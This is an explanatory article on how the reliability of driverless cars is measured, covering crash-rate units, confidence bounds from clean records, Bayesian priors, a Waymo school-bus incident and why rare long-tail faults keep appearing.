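# The reliability of driverless cars: how rare failures are measured and why fixing them is hard

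## What does reliability mean for a driverless car?

A driverless car is driven entirely by an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, with no human standing by to take over. Its reliability is the probability that it covers a stated distance, under stated conditions, without failing. Engineers use the word in the same sense for pumps and aircraft engines. Reliability is narrower than safety, which also depends on how much harm each failure does. A car that often stalls at green lights is unreliable, though it may hurt few people.

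Fatal crashes, the failures that matter most, are very rare even when humans drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, reports in *Quick Facts 2024* that people in the United States drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024 and 39,254 people died in traffic crashes. That is one death for every 84 million miles. A car that covers 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to drive that far.

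### The automated driving system

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 has no automation, and at Levels 1 and 2 the system helps a human who remains the driver. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but may signal a human to take over. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human can.

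Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are Level 4 vehicles. *Level 4* (2024), a glossary entry from the EU-funded project FAME, gives the SAE definition, in which the automated driving system performs the whole driving task, and also the fallback when something goes wrong, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". In practice the fallback usually means bringing the car to a safe stop. A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to drive. Any reliability figure holds only inside that domain, so if a fleet doesn't drive in snow, its record is no evidence of how reliable it would be there.

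A person elsewhere may still give a driverless vehicle information or advice while the ADS continues to drive. This is called remote assistance.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 35 mph along an undivided four-lane street. A school bus has stopped on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.

Most driverless car designs combine cameras with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses; some developers rely almost entirely on cameras. Perception software turns the sensors' raw signals into a description of the scene: a bus, stationary, 40 metres ahead, lights flashing, with a child at the kerb. Prediction software estimates what each object might do next, including, for instance, a small probability that the child runs across the road in the next three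 seconds. Planning software scores possible paths for collision risk, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and in this case should choose to stop short of the bus. Control software converts the chosen path into steering and braking commands and corrects for small deviations. The cycle repeats many times a second; at 35 mph, the car moves about five feet in a tenth of a second.

Errors carry through this chain. If the perception software misses the stop arms and classifies the bus as an ordinary parked one, the planner may produce a path that would be right for passing a parked bus. The mistake becomes visible two steps later, when the car fails to brake.

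Perception is mostly learned from data. Engineers show a neural network a very large number of labelled examples and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels, so no line of code describes what a school bus looks like. Prediction software usually learns from recordings of real traffic. Planning varies more between developers. Some of it is hand-written rules and search, and some is networks trained to imitate human driving or to improve by trial and error in simulation. Control still mostly uses ordinary equations of vehicle motion.

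A different design replaces the separate modules with a single end-to-end network, trained as a whole on examples of driving, that turns sensor data into a path or even steering and pedal commands. Supporters argue that modules pass on only what their designers thought to include. A perception module may report "pedestrian, walking pace" but omit the turn of the head that shows she has seen the car. Joint training can preserve such details, but failures can be harder to diagnose. An engineer can check a modular system's log to see whether a bus was in the list of objects, while a pure end-to-end network may have no such list. In hybrid designs, developers train the parts jointly but keep some readable intermediate outputs and add hand-written safety checks.

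### Faults, failures and crashes

A fault is a flaw in design, software, training or parts that causes failures under some conditions. A failure is an event in which the car does not do what it should, and a crash is one possible result. A fault can go unnoticed for millions of miles until those conditions occur, and many failures do not lead to a crash. Some crashes happen even though the ADS did nothing wrong, such as when another driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

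The school-bus scene comes from a real case. On 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an unoccupied car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came upon a bus loading pupils in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its automated driving system then sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

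Nobody was hit, so this was a failure without a crash. The fault could lie in perception that did not resolve the question, in a design that let one wrong answer decide it, or in whatever led the agent to give that answer. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the account in March 2026. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and national crash statistics include none of the six events. A failure rate therefore means little unless its author states which events it counts.

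Safety engineers also separate random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, such as when a connector corrodes or a bearing in a spinning lidar seizes. Engineers can measure failures per hour by running many units on a test bench. A second unit gives good protection because the two seldom fail at the same time.

A systematic failure comes from a flaw that every copy of a system shares. In December 2025, during a federal inquiry into its cars passing school buses, Waymo reported a recall with a software update that covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the same generation of its automated driving system (ADS). Any of those cars is liable to make the same error in the same situation. A backup computer running the same software helps little because it has the same flaw.

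It may seem odd to speak of a failure *rate* for software that errs in the same way every time. Most of the chance comes from the road. If the car meets situation *i* on average *e*ᵢ times per mile, and fails in a fraction *p*ᵢ of those meetings, then

failure rate = *e*₁*p*₁ + *e*₂*p*₂ + *e*₃*p*₃ + …

with one term for every kind of situation. The fractions need not be 0 or 1, since no two meetings are quite alike: the sun is lower, or a van hides half the bus. Take some invented numbers. A fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 50 of them, which makes one failure per 250,000 miles. One car might go for years without such a failure. Three thousand cars driving 150 miles a day each would produce nearly two a day. If the operator kept the cars off the road during the school run, the rate would fall to almost nothing with the software unchanged. A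 failure rate for an ADS therefore belongs to a particular software version in a particular place, and it can change when either does.

### Failure rate and exposure

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per mile or per hour of driving, and exposure is the miles or hours over which someone counts them. The simplest estimate divides the failures observed by the miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set out the link to reliability. If *F* is the probability of a failure in any one mile, the reliability over that mile is *R* = 1 − *F*, and the probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is *R*ⁿ. The US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, corresponds to a per-mile reliability of 99.9999989%. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that one mile's outcome does not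 affect the next. (How many clean miles it takes to prove a given rate is a separate calculation.)

Failures can be counted per hour, which suits hardware that ages whenever it is switched on, or per mile, which suits comparisons with human drivers because official statistics use miles. Kalra and Paddock converted between the two by assuming that a test fleet averages 25 mph. At 50 mph, the same number of miles would take half as many hours.

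The numerator is more of a problem because one crash can involve several vehicles and kill or injure several people. Deaths per mile, fatal crashes per mile and crash-involved vehicles per mile are therefore three different units. The following rates for 2024 are each count divided by total US vehicle miles. The counts of injury crashes are from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and the vehicle counts are NHTSA estimates that the National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit, lists beside its own.

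| Severity | People killed or injured per 100 million miles | Crashes per 100 million miles | Vehicles in those crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.19 killed | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Injury | 74 injured | 51 | 93 |
| All police-reported | – | 188 | 332 |

A fleet operator's crash rate should usually be compared with the last column. The operator counts every crash involving one of its cars and divides by the miles its cars drove. If every owner in the country did the same and added up the crashes, a two-car crash would be counted twice, so the total would be the number of vehicles in crashes. Comparing a fleet's rate with 188 instead of 332 makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it is.

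The choice of unit can make the same safety record look terrible or ordinary. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's test cars, which nearly always had a trained operator behind the wheel, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and were in 11 crashes. That is roughly 850 crashes per 100 million miles, more than four times the 2013 national rate of 190 reported crashes. But seven of the 11 were too minor to require a report to the motor-vehicle authorities. The remaining four give a rate of about 310, close to the 2024 rate of 332 vehicles in police-reported crashes. Four crashes are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the years and reporting rules do not match.

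### How rarely human drivers fail

Official death rates have changed since the RAND study. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), the rate rose from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to a projected 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives the newest figure, an estimated 1.02 for January to June 2026, with 16,750 deaths. The fair comparison is with 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because the first half of the year tends to be less deadly than the second.

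The table below converts these rates into miles and hours. The last column gives the expected number of events in a thousand hours of driving at 25 mph, or 25,000 miles.

| Event | Period and source | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event | Hours per event at 25 mph | Expected in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 2013, Kalra and Paddock | 190 | 526,000 | 21,000 | 0.048 |
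| Reported injury | 2013, Kalra and Paddock | 77 | 1.3 million | 52,000 | 0.019 |
| Death | 2013, Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 | 92 million | 3.7 million | 0.0003 |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 2024, NSC | 332 | 301,000 | 12,000 | 0.083 |
| Police-reported crash | 2024, NHTSA | 188 | 533,000 | 21,000 | 0.047 |
| Person injured | 2024, NHTSA | 74 | 1.4 million | 54,000 | 0.018 |
| Death | 2024, NHTSA | 1.19 | 84 million | 3.4 million | 0.0003 |
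| Death | January–June 2026, NHTSA | 1.02 | 98 million | 3.9 million | 0.0003 |

An average human driver has about a 92% chance of driving a thousand hours without a police-reported crash, based on the 2024 rate of 0.083 crashes per thousand hours and assuming that rate is constant. A driver who crashes ten times as often would still have about a 44% chance. A thousand hours without a crash is therefore not enough to distinguish a good driver from a dangerous one, and measuring the rate of deaths would take thousands of times longer.

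These rates depend on how many crashes and injuries are reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite research suggesting that official figures miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries, and they give higher estimates of 382 crashes and 103 injuries per 100 million miles. The NSC count for 2024, which includes unreported crashes, is 13.1 million, compared with 6.18 million in police reports. At 25 mph, the NSC count works out to about one crash every 10,000 hours. A robotaxi operator whose sensors record every scrape will log events that human drivers never report, so comparing its logs with police data would be unfair to the robotaxi.

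The national rates also mix very different kinds of driving, covering trucks, buses and motorcycles as well as cars. In 2024 motorcycles accounted for under 1% of the miles in NHTSA's figures, but motorcyclists made up 16% of the deaths. Death rates vary by state, and for the first quarter of 2026 NHTSA estimated 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. A robotaxi fleet that operates in a few cities should be compared with a human benchmark adjusted to the same streets and the same kinds of crash.

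## How many miles does it take to prove a failure rate?

A fleet that has never killed anyone has an observed death rate of zero, but its true rate is almost certainly higher. Its record still sets an upper limit on the true rate, because above some rate, driving that many miles without a death would be very unlikely. The limit falls as the fleet drives more miles without a death, and we can calculate how fast using simple probability.

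### The ceiling from a clean record

Let λ be the failure rate per mile and *n* the number of miles driven. The chance of a clean record over those miles is (1 − λ)ⁿ. When λ is very small, this is almost exactly

P(no failures) = exp(−λ*n*)

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. This is the simplest case of the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently and at a constant average rate. The product λ*n* is the expected number of failures. A car that should fail once over the distance, on average, still has a 37% chance of a clean record. If it should fail twice, the chance is 14%, and if three times, 5%.

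Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a failure. If its true failure rate were above 3/*n* per mile, it would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far with no failures. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. (The exact bound is ln(20)/*n*, or about 2.996/*n*, where ln is the natural logarithm.)

The 95% means that a fleet whose failure rate is above the ceiling has at least a 95% chance of having a failure during the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular fleet is below the ceiling. Nobody can calculate that chance without assuming how likely the various failure rates were before the driving began.

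The constant 3 applies to 95% confidence. It is 0.69 for 50% confidence, 1.39 for 75% and 4.61 for 99%. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. Failures also raise the constant. At 95% confidence, the bound is 4.74/*n* after one failure and 6.30/*n* after two.

### A thousand clean hours

The formula also works with hours in place of miles. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 0.003 failures per hour, or one failure in 334 hours. That is about 3,000 failures in a million hours. The 50% upper bound is about 690 failures in a million hours, and the 99% upper bound is about 4,600.

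Lowering the bound to one failure per million hours takes three million hours of driving without a failure. One car driving day and night would need 342 years. A fleet of 3,000 cars, driving a thousand hours each, could do it in six weeks if they all run the same software and their hours count as independent evidence.

### How far a test fleet must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to road deaths, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the human benchmark. The number of miles needed depends heavily on what the developer wants to prove.

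The least demanding claim is that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one. If *R* is the reliability over one mile and *C* is the confidence level, the number of failure-free miles needed is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

which for small failure rates is the rule of three again. With *C* = 95% and *R* = 99.9999989%, it comes to 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

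The required mileage depends on the benchmark. It rises to 294 million miles at the newer US rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers the first half of 2026. It falls to 177 million if the measure is how many of the fleet's own cars are involved in fatal crashes, for which the 2024 benchmark is 1.69 vehicles per 100 million miles.

A developer may instead want to estimate the death rate to within some margin, which requires observing some deaths. If *x* deaths occur, chance alone typically moves the count by about √*x*, so the 95% margin is 1.96√*x* either way, or 1.96/√*x* as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20%, *x* must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. Halving the margin to 10% would quadruple both the deaths and the miles required.

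The strongest claim is that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Here Kalra and Paddock used a significance test, which starts from the assumption that the fleet is no better than humans and rejects it only if the death count is surprisingly low. They allowed a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. The formula is

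*n* = λ₁ × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate. The number *z*₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and *z*₂ depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that it detects an improvement that really exists.

If *z*₂ is zero, the power is 50% and the required distance is 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 43 for the fleet and 54 for human drivers. But 43 is also about the highest count that passes the test, so a fleet that truly is 20% safer would fail about half the time by chance. Raising the power to 80% increases *z*₂ to 0.842 and the distance to 11 billion miles, over which the expected number of deaths is 99 for the fleet and 124 for human drivers.

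Kalra and Paddock give the same results for injuries and crashes, with the driving time for a hundred cars in brackets:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
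| Rate is lower than the human one, if truly 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A modern fleet would need less time. Three thousand cars driving 150 miles a day cover 164 million miles a year, so they would need 20 months to drive the 275 million miles and almost 70 years to drive the 11 billion. A fleet that size can drive enough miles to measure crash and injury rates, which is why most comparisons with human drivers start with those.

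Even these distances are on the low side, because the test uses a fixed number for the human death rate, which is actually an estimate and changes over time. In 1994, the US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock say a fairer test would treat both the human and the driverless rates as uncertain, which takes more miles. They also mention an alternative that takes fewer miles. If the public accepted cars that were probably better than human drivers but might be slightly worse, a developer would only have to show that the cars' death rate didn't exceed the human rate by more than that small margin.

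### Large improvements are easier to prove

Most of the 11 billion miles comes from the smallness of the improvement. If the fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate by a fraction *A*, the formula becomes

*n* = 567 million × (1 − *A*) / *A*²

for 95% confidence and 80% power. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, a distance that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous", and a 50% improvement only 1.13 billion.

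The formula becomes unreliable for improvements above roughly 31%. It approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, which is reasonable only when the expected number of deaths is above about 30, and for larger improvements the expected number is lower than that. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too few, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

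An exact Poisson calculation avoids the problem. It finds the shortest test distance, and the most deaths allowed over that distance, for which a fleet with the human death rate would pass only 5% of the time and the safer fleet at least 80% of the time.

| True improvement on the human death rate | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact Poisson calculation | Most deaths permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
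| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | 12.9 billion miles | 121 |
| 50% | 1.13 billion | 1.78 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |
| 99% | 6 million | 275 million | 0 |

A fleet that is five times as safe as human drivers could probably show it in under 600 million miles, or three and a half years for 3,000 cars. But the developer has to choose the distance without knowing the true improvement. A fleet that was only 50% safer would have a 39% chance of passing the 578-million-mile test, and failing it would not show that the fleet was unsafe.

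### What a clean record predicts

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Civil aircraft rules called for some critical equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long it would take to measure failure rates this low by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy, they would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very crude estimate of the rate.

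Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Human driving comes close to that, with 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 mph and the 2013 death rate. A car a hundred times safer would be well within the range they considered untestable, although a robotaxi operator can run far more copies of its system on the road than an aircraft maker can on a test bench.

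Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut in which engineers test a program, repair each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug that must be fixed to reach the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. It would take this long because the bugs that remain late in testing seldom cause failures.

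Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* what to expect from a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They used Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates those probabilities after it (the posterior). The update multiplies each rate's prior probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

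Suppose the observer has no idea what the failure rate is and gives every rate the same weight, which is a flat prior. After *t*₀ clean hours, the weight on each rate λ is proportional to exp(−λ*t*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours at that rate is exp(−λ*t*). Averaging over all the rates gives

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance of no failure is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another thousand. It has a 95% chance of getting through just the next 53 hours without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of getting through the next million.

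A flat prior is arguably too pessimistic, since it gives very high failure rates as much weight as low ones. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula allows other priors. A common one, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on low rates and raises the chance of a second failure-free thousand hours to 71%, but the chance of a failure-free million hours is still only 3%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree about how to represent ignorance, but no such choice would make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

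A strong prior belief can close this gap. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a buyer wants software with an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and is prepared to test it for a thousand hours. Before the test begins, the buyer must already more or less believe that the software meets the target.

Some engineers concluded that demanding numbers for software reliability was a waste of effort. Others used the same papers to defend certification by good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed with both. They argued that anyone who says one set of practices makes software safer than another is already making a claim about probabilities. They also corrected a common misreading, explaining that they had never set a numerical limit on what testing could prove and that the limit varies with the system, the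 evidence and the budget.

### Starting from a prior belief

If strong beliefs are unavoidable, someone has to state them and work out what follows from them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues did this for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

The usual Bayesian approach asks for a complete prior, with a weight for every possible failure rate. Few people hold such detailed beliefs, so analysts tend to pick a shape that is mathematically convenient. With plenty of failures to count, the data soon swamp that choice. With none or one, the shape largely decides the answer, and it can easily be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. In their main example the assessor believes only that:

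- there is a 90% chance that the car's death rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, which is one death in 9.2 billion miles and a hundred times better than human drivers in 2013;
- the rate can't be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or some other part could always fail catastrophically.

Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. The method finds the one that, after the test, leaves the assessor least confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior always puts all its probability on two failure rates.

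After a clean record, the worst case is that the 90% falls on a car that only just meets the goal, with one death in 9.2 billion miles, and the other 10% on a car very slightly worse than a human driver. Of all the cars that fall short of the human standard, the second car is the most likely to keep a clean record, so it is the hardest to detect.

The rest is arithmetic on odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. Each clean mile favours it slightly more, and after *n* clean miles the odds have grown by a factor of exp((*p* − ε)*n*), where *p* is the human death rate and ε is the goal. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11, and

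*n* = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million

compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. The result depends strongly on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues report the distances for 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the others:

| Prior belief that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it matches humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
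| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out undecided needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's formula requires, while one who starts out 95% sure needs none because they already have the required confidence. In the headline example, most of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before any driving, and the 69 million miles only double the odds.

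A single death during those 69 million miles would also overturn the conclusion. The worst prior would then put its 90% probability on the lowest rate the assessor allows, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death is nearly impossible at that rate, so confidence that the car is good would fall from 95% to about two in a million. Getting back to 95% would take about 1.6 billion miles in total with no further deaths, compared with 435 million under the ordinary Poisson bound. Much of that difference comes from the 10⁻¹⁵ floor, which seems harmless as long as no one has died.

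This prior also can never support a claim that the car is better than the goal, however many clean miles it drives. The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to know. Estimating the expected death rate requires a different one, and Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong prior gives answers that look cautious but are too optimistic.

### Could anyone justify that prior?

It is remarkable to be 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The hard part is being that sure of any real improvement. The size of the improvement has less effect than it seems on the number of clean miles needed. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the car is ten times safer, the number rises from 69 million to 76 million. If the assessor is 90% sure only that it is twice as safe, the number rises to 137 million.

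Using road miles to justify that prior belief would defeat its purpose, which is to reduce the miles needed. Showing at 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver takes 21 billion failure-free miles, and all driverless fleets together have so far driven hundreds of millions. Even showing that it is twice as safe would take 422 million miles, more than the prior would save.

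Zhao and colleagues base the starting belief on the car's design instead. A developer could pair the learned driving software with a much simpler safety system that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers could check the simple system by conventional methods, then find what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar checks proved free of dangerous faults over long use. They would take that fraction as the starting belief that the new system is also free of such faults. Failure-free driving in simulation would strengthen that belief.

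This argument is sound for a relay that cuts power to a motor, but applying it to a whole car in traffic raises several difficulties, including a shortage of earlier examples. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of *m* earlier projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would need eight earlier driving systems already known to meet the goal. No system is known to meet it, because none has been driven far enough to find out.

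Another difficulty is that the two systems may fail together. In an invented example, the driving software makes a potentially deadly mistake once in a million miles, and the safety system misses one such mistake in 10,000. If the two fail independently, there is one death in 10 billion miles, slightly better than the goal. But a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for both to detect. If cases like this make the safety system miss one in 100 of the driving software's mistakes instead, there is one death in 100 million miles, roughly the human rate.

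Experiments have found evidence that this happens. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers' experiments had similar results.

The human benchmark counts every death, including those in which another driver runs a red light or drifts across the centre line. To reach a hundredth of the human rate, a driverless car would have to avoid nearly all of those crashes too, and no check of its own software can show that it would.

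Zhao and colleagues think people can reasonably argue for beliefs of this form, though not necessarily at the level in the example, and they say more research is needed on how to support strong enough beliefs. On present evidence, nobody could justify the 90% figure for the death rate of a whole car. The method is more useful for narrower and less extreme claims. For example, showing a rate below one failure in 1,000 miles takes 3,000 miles of testing under the rule of three, but less than 1,000 with a 90% prior belief in a rate of one in 10,000.

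### Constant rate, independent miles, unchanged software

These calculations all assume that the failure rate stays the same from mile to mile, but it varies with rain, darkness and traffic. The bound still holds if the car's future driving has the same mixture of conditions as the test. If the mixture changes, the true rate can be far above the bound. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and only 1% of them are in heavy rain. The record then includes just 2.75 million miles of heavy rain, which is consistent with a death rate in those conditions a hundred times the human one. If the operator expands to a city where 10% of the miles are in heavy rain, the overall death rate there could be ten times the human one without contradicting the record.

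Cars that share software, maps and a city can fail together, which violates the assumption that miles are independent. For example, a power cut that knocks out the traffic lights can disrupt dozens of cars within minutes. If failures tend to occur in groups of five, *n* miles without a failure put an upper limit of 3/*n* on the rate of groups, so the upper limit on the rate of failures is 15/*n*. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it for later work.

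The assumption that the software stays the same is the hardest to defend, because developers keep changing it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the same research, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) say they would expect changes to the learned software to make the constant-rate model inapplicable. They suggest that the model might still work as a first approximation if an unchanging safety system prevents most accidents, but this brings back the difficulties above. They add that a death during testing could force a redesign, which could make the earlier record obsolete.

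Restarting the count with each release leaves few miles by which to judge any one version. A fleet that covers 164 million miles a year and gets new software every month drives about 14 million miles on each version. If nobody dies in those miles, the 95% upper bound on that version's death rate is 22 per 100 million miles, twenty times the human rate. Counting miles from older versions requires some reason to think that the new one is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, and they could see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

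## Why do new kinds of failure keep appearing as the miles add up?

Even if every repair worked perfectly and broke nothing else, a driverless fleet would probably keep failing in new ways, because some faults appear so rarely that they can stay hidden for millions of miles. Engineers call the situations that expose these faults the long tail. Each is rare, but there are so many that together they make up much of the risk.

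Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, made the argument in a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He compared two systems that fail equally often but have very different numbers of faults. The example below makes the same comparison with smaller numbers.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

Two cars each fail once per 10,000 miles, so a passenger could not tell them apart. But one has 10 faults that each cause a failure once per 100,000 miles, while the other has 10,000 faults that each cause a failure once per 100 million miles.

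Engineers now drive each car for a million miles and perfectly repair every fault the first time it shows. In the 10-fault car, the chance that a given fault stays hidden for that long is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers almost certainly find all ten. In the 10,000-fault car, each fault has only a 1% chance of showing. The engineers repair about 100 faults, ten times as many as in the other car, but 9,900 remain and the car still fails once every 10,100 miles.

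More generally, if fault *i* causes λᵢ failures per mile and engineers repair it on sight, the expected failure rate after *n* miles is

remaining rate = λ₁exp(−λ₁*n*) + λ₂exp(−λ₂*n*) + …

A term in this sum is largest when λᵢ = 1/*n*. So after a million miles, the single fault that adds most to the remaining failure rate is one that appears about once in a million miles. More frequent faults are probably already gone, and much rarer ones each add little. After 100 million miles, the fault that adds most is one that appears about once in 100 million miles.

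A real car presumably has faults of many different frequencies. A third invented car also starts at one failure per 10,000 miles, and it has 2 faults that each cause a failure once per 100,000 miles, 20 that each do so once per million, 200 once per 10 million, 2,000 once per 100 million and 20,000 once per billion. The table gives the average miles per failure for all three cars.

| Miles driven, with every fault repaired on sight | 10 faults | 10,000 faults | 22,222 faults of mixed frequency |
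|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 27,000 | 10,010 | 11,700 |
| 1 million | 220 million | 10,100 | 15,300 |
| 10 million | almost certainly no faults left | 11,100 | 22,100 |
| 100 million | – | 27,200 | 39,300 |
| 1 billion | – | 220 million | 136,000 |

The mixed car keeps improving, but up to 100 million miles, each tenfold increase in distance less than doubles the miles per failure. The engineers find about 74 faults in the first million miles and another 3,300 by 100 million.

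New kinds of failure can therefore keep turning up while the car becomes more reliable. The number of failures per month can rise too. Between 1 million and 10 million miles, the mixed car's failure rate falls by about a third, but if the operator is by then driving ten times as many miles a month, it will see about seven times as many failures a month.

The example doesn't prove that real roads are like this, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. But if they are, a company that relies only on test driving and fixing the failures it finds may never reach acceptable safety, as he warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He concluded that a car also needs to detect when it has met something unexpected, and to stay safe while it is unsure what to do.

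### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

An operator can get some idea of which car it has by applying the Good–Turing estimate to its own log of failures. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet caught.

Suppose a fleet records *N* failures and engineers sort them by kind. If *N*₁ kinds appear exactly once, then

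chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

For example, a fleet might record 200 failures in a million miles, including 50 of kinds that occurred only once. About a quarter (50/200) of its future failures would then be of kinds nobody has seen. Dividing the 50 by the miles driven instead gives the rate of these new kinds of failure, 50 per million miles.

The estimate works because, over *n* miles, each fault's expected contribution to the number of one-off failures is exactly *n* times its expected contribution to the rate of failures from unseen faults. A fault with rate λ causes exactly one failure in that distance with probability λ*n* exp(−λ*n*). It causes none with probability exp(−λ*n*), and in that case it adds λ to the unseen rate. The ratio is the same for every fault, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how many faults there are or how often each one causes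 a failure.

If engineers drove each car for a million miles without repairing anything, it would fail about 100 times. In the 10-fault car, each fault would cause about ten failures, so almost none would be one-offs and the estimate would be close to zero. In the 10,000-fault car, about 99 of the 100 failures would be one-offs, so the estimate would be about 99%.

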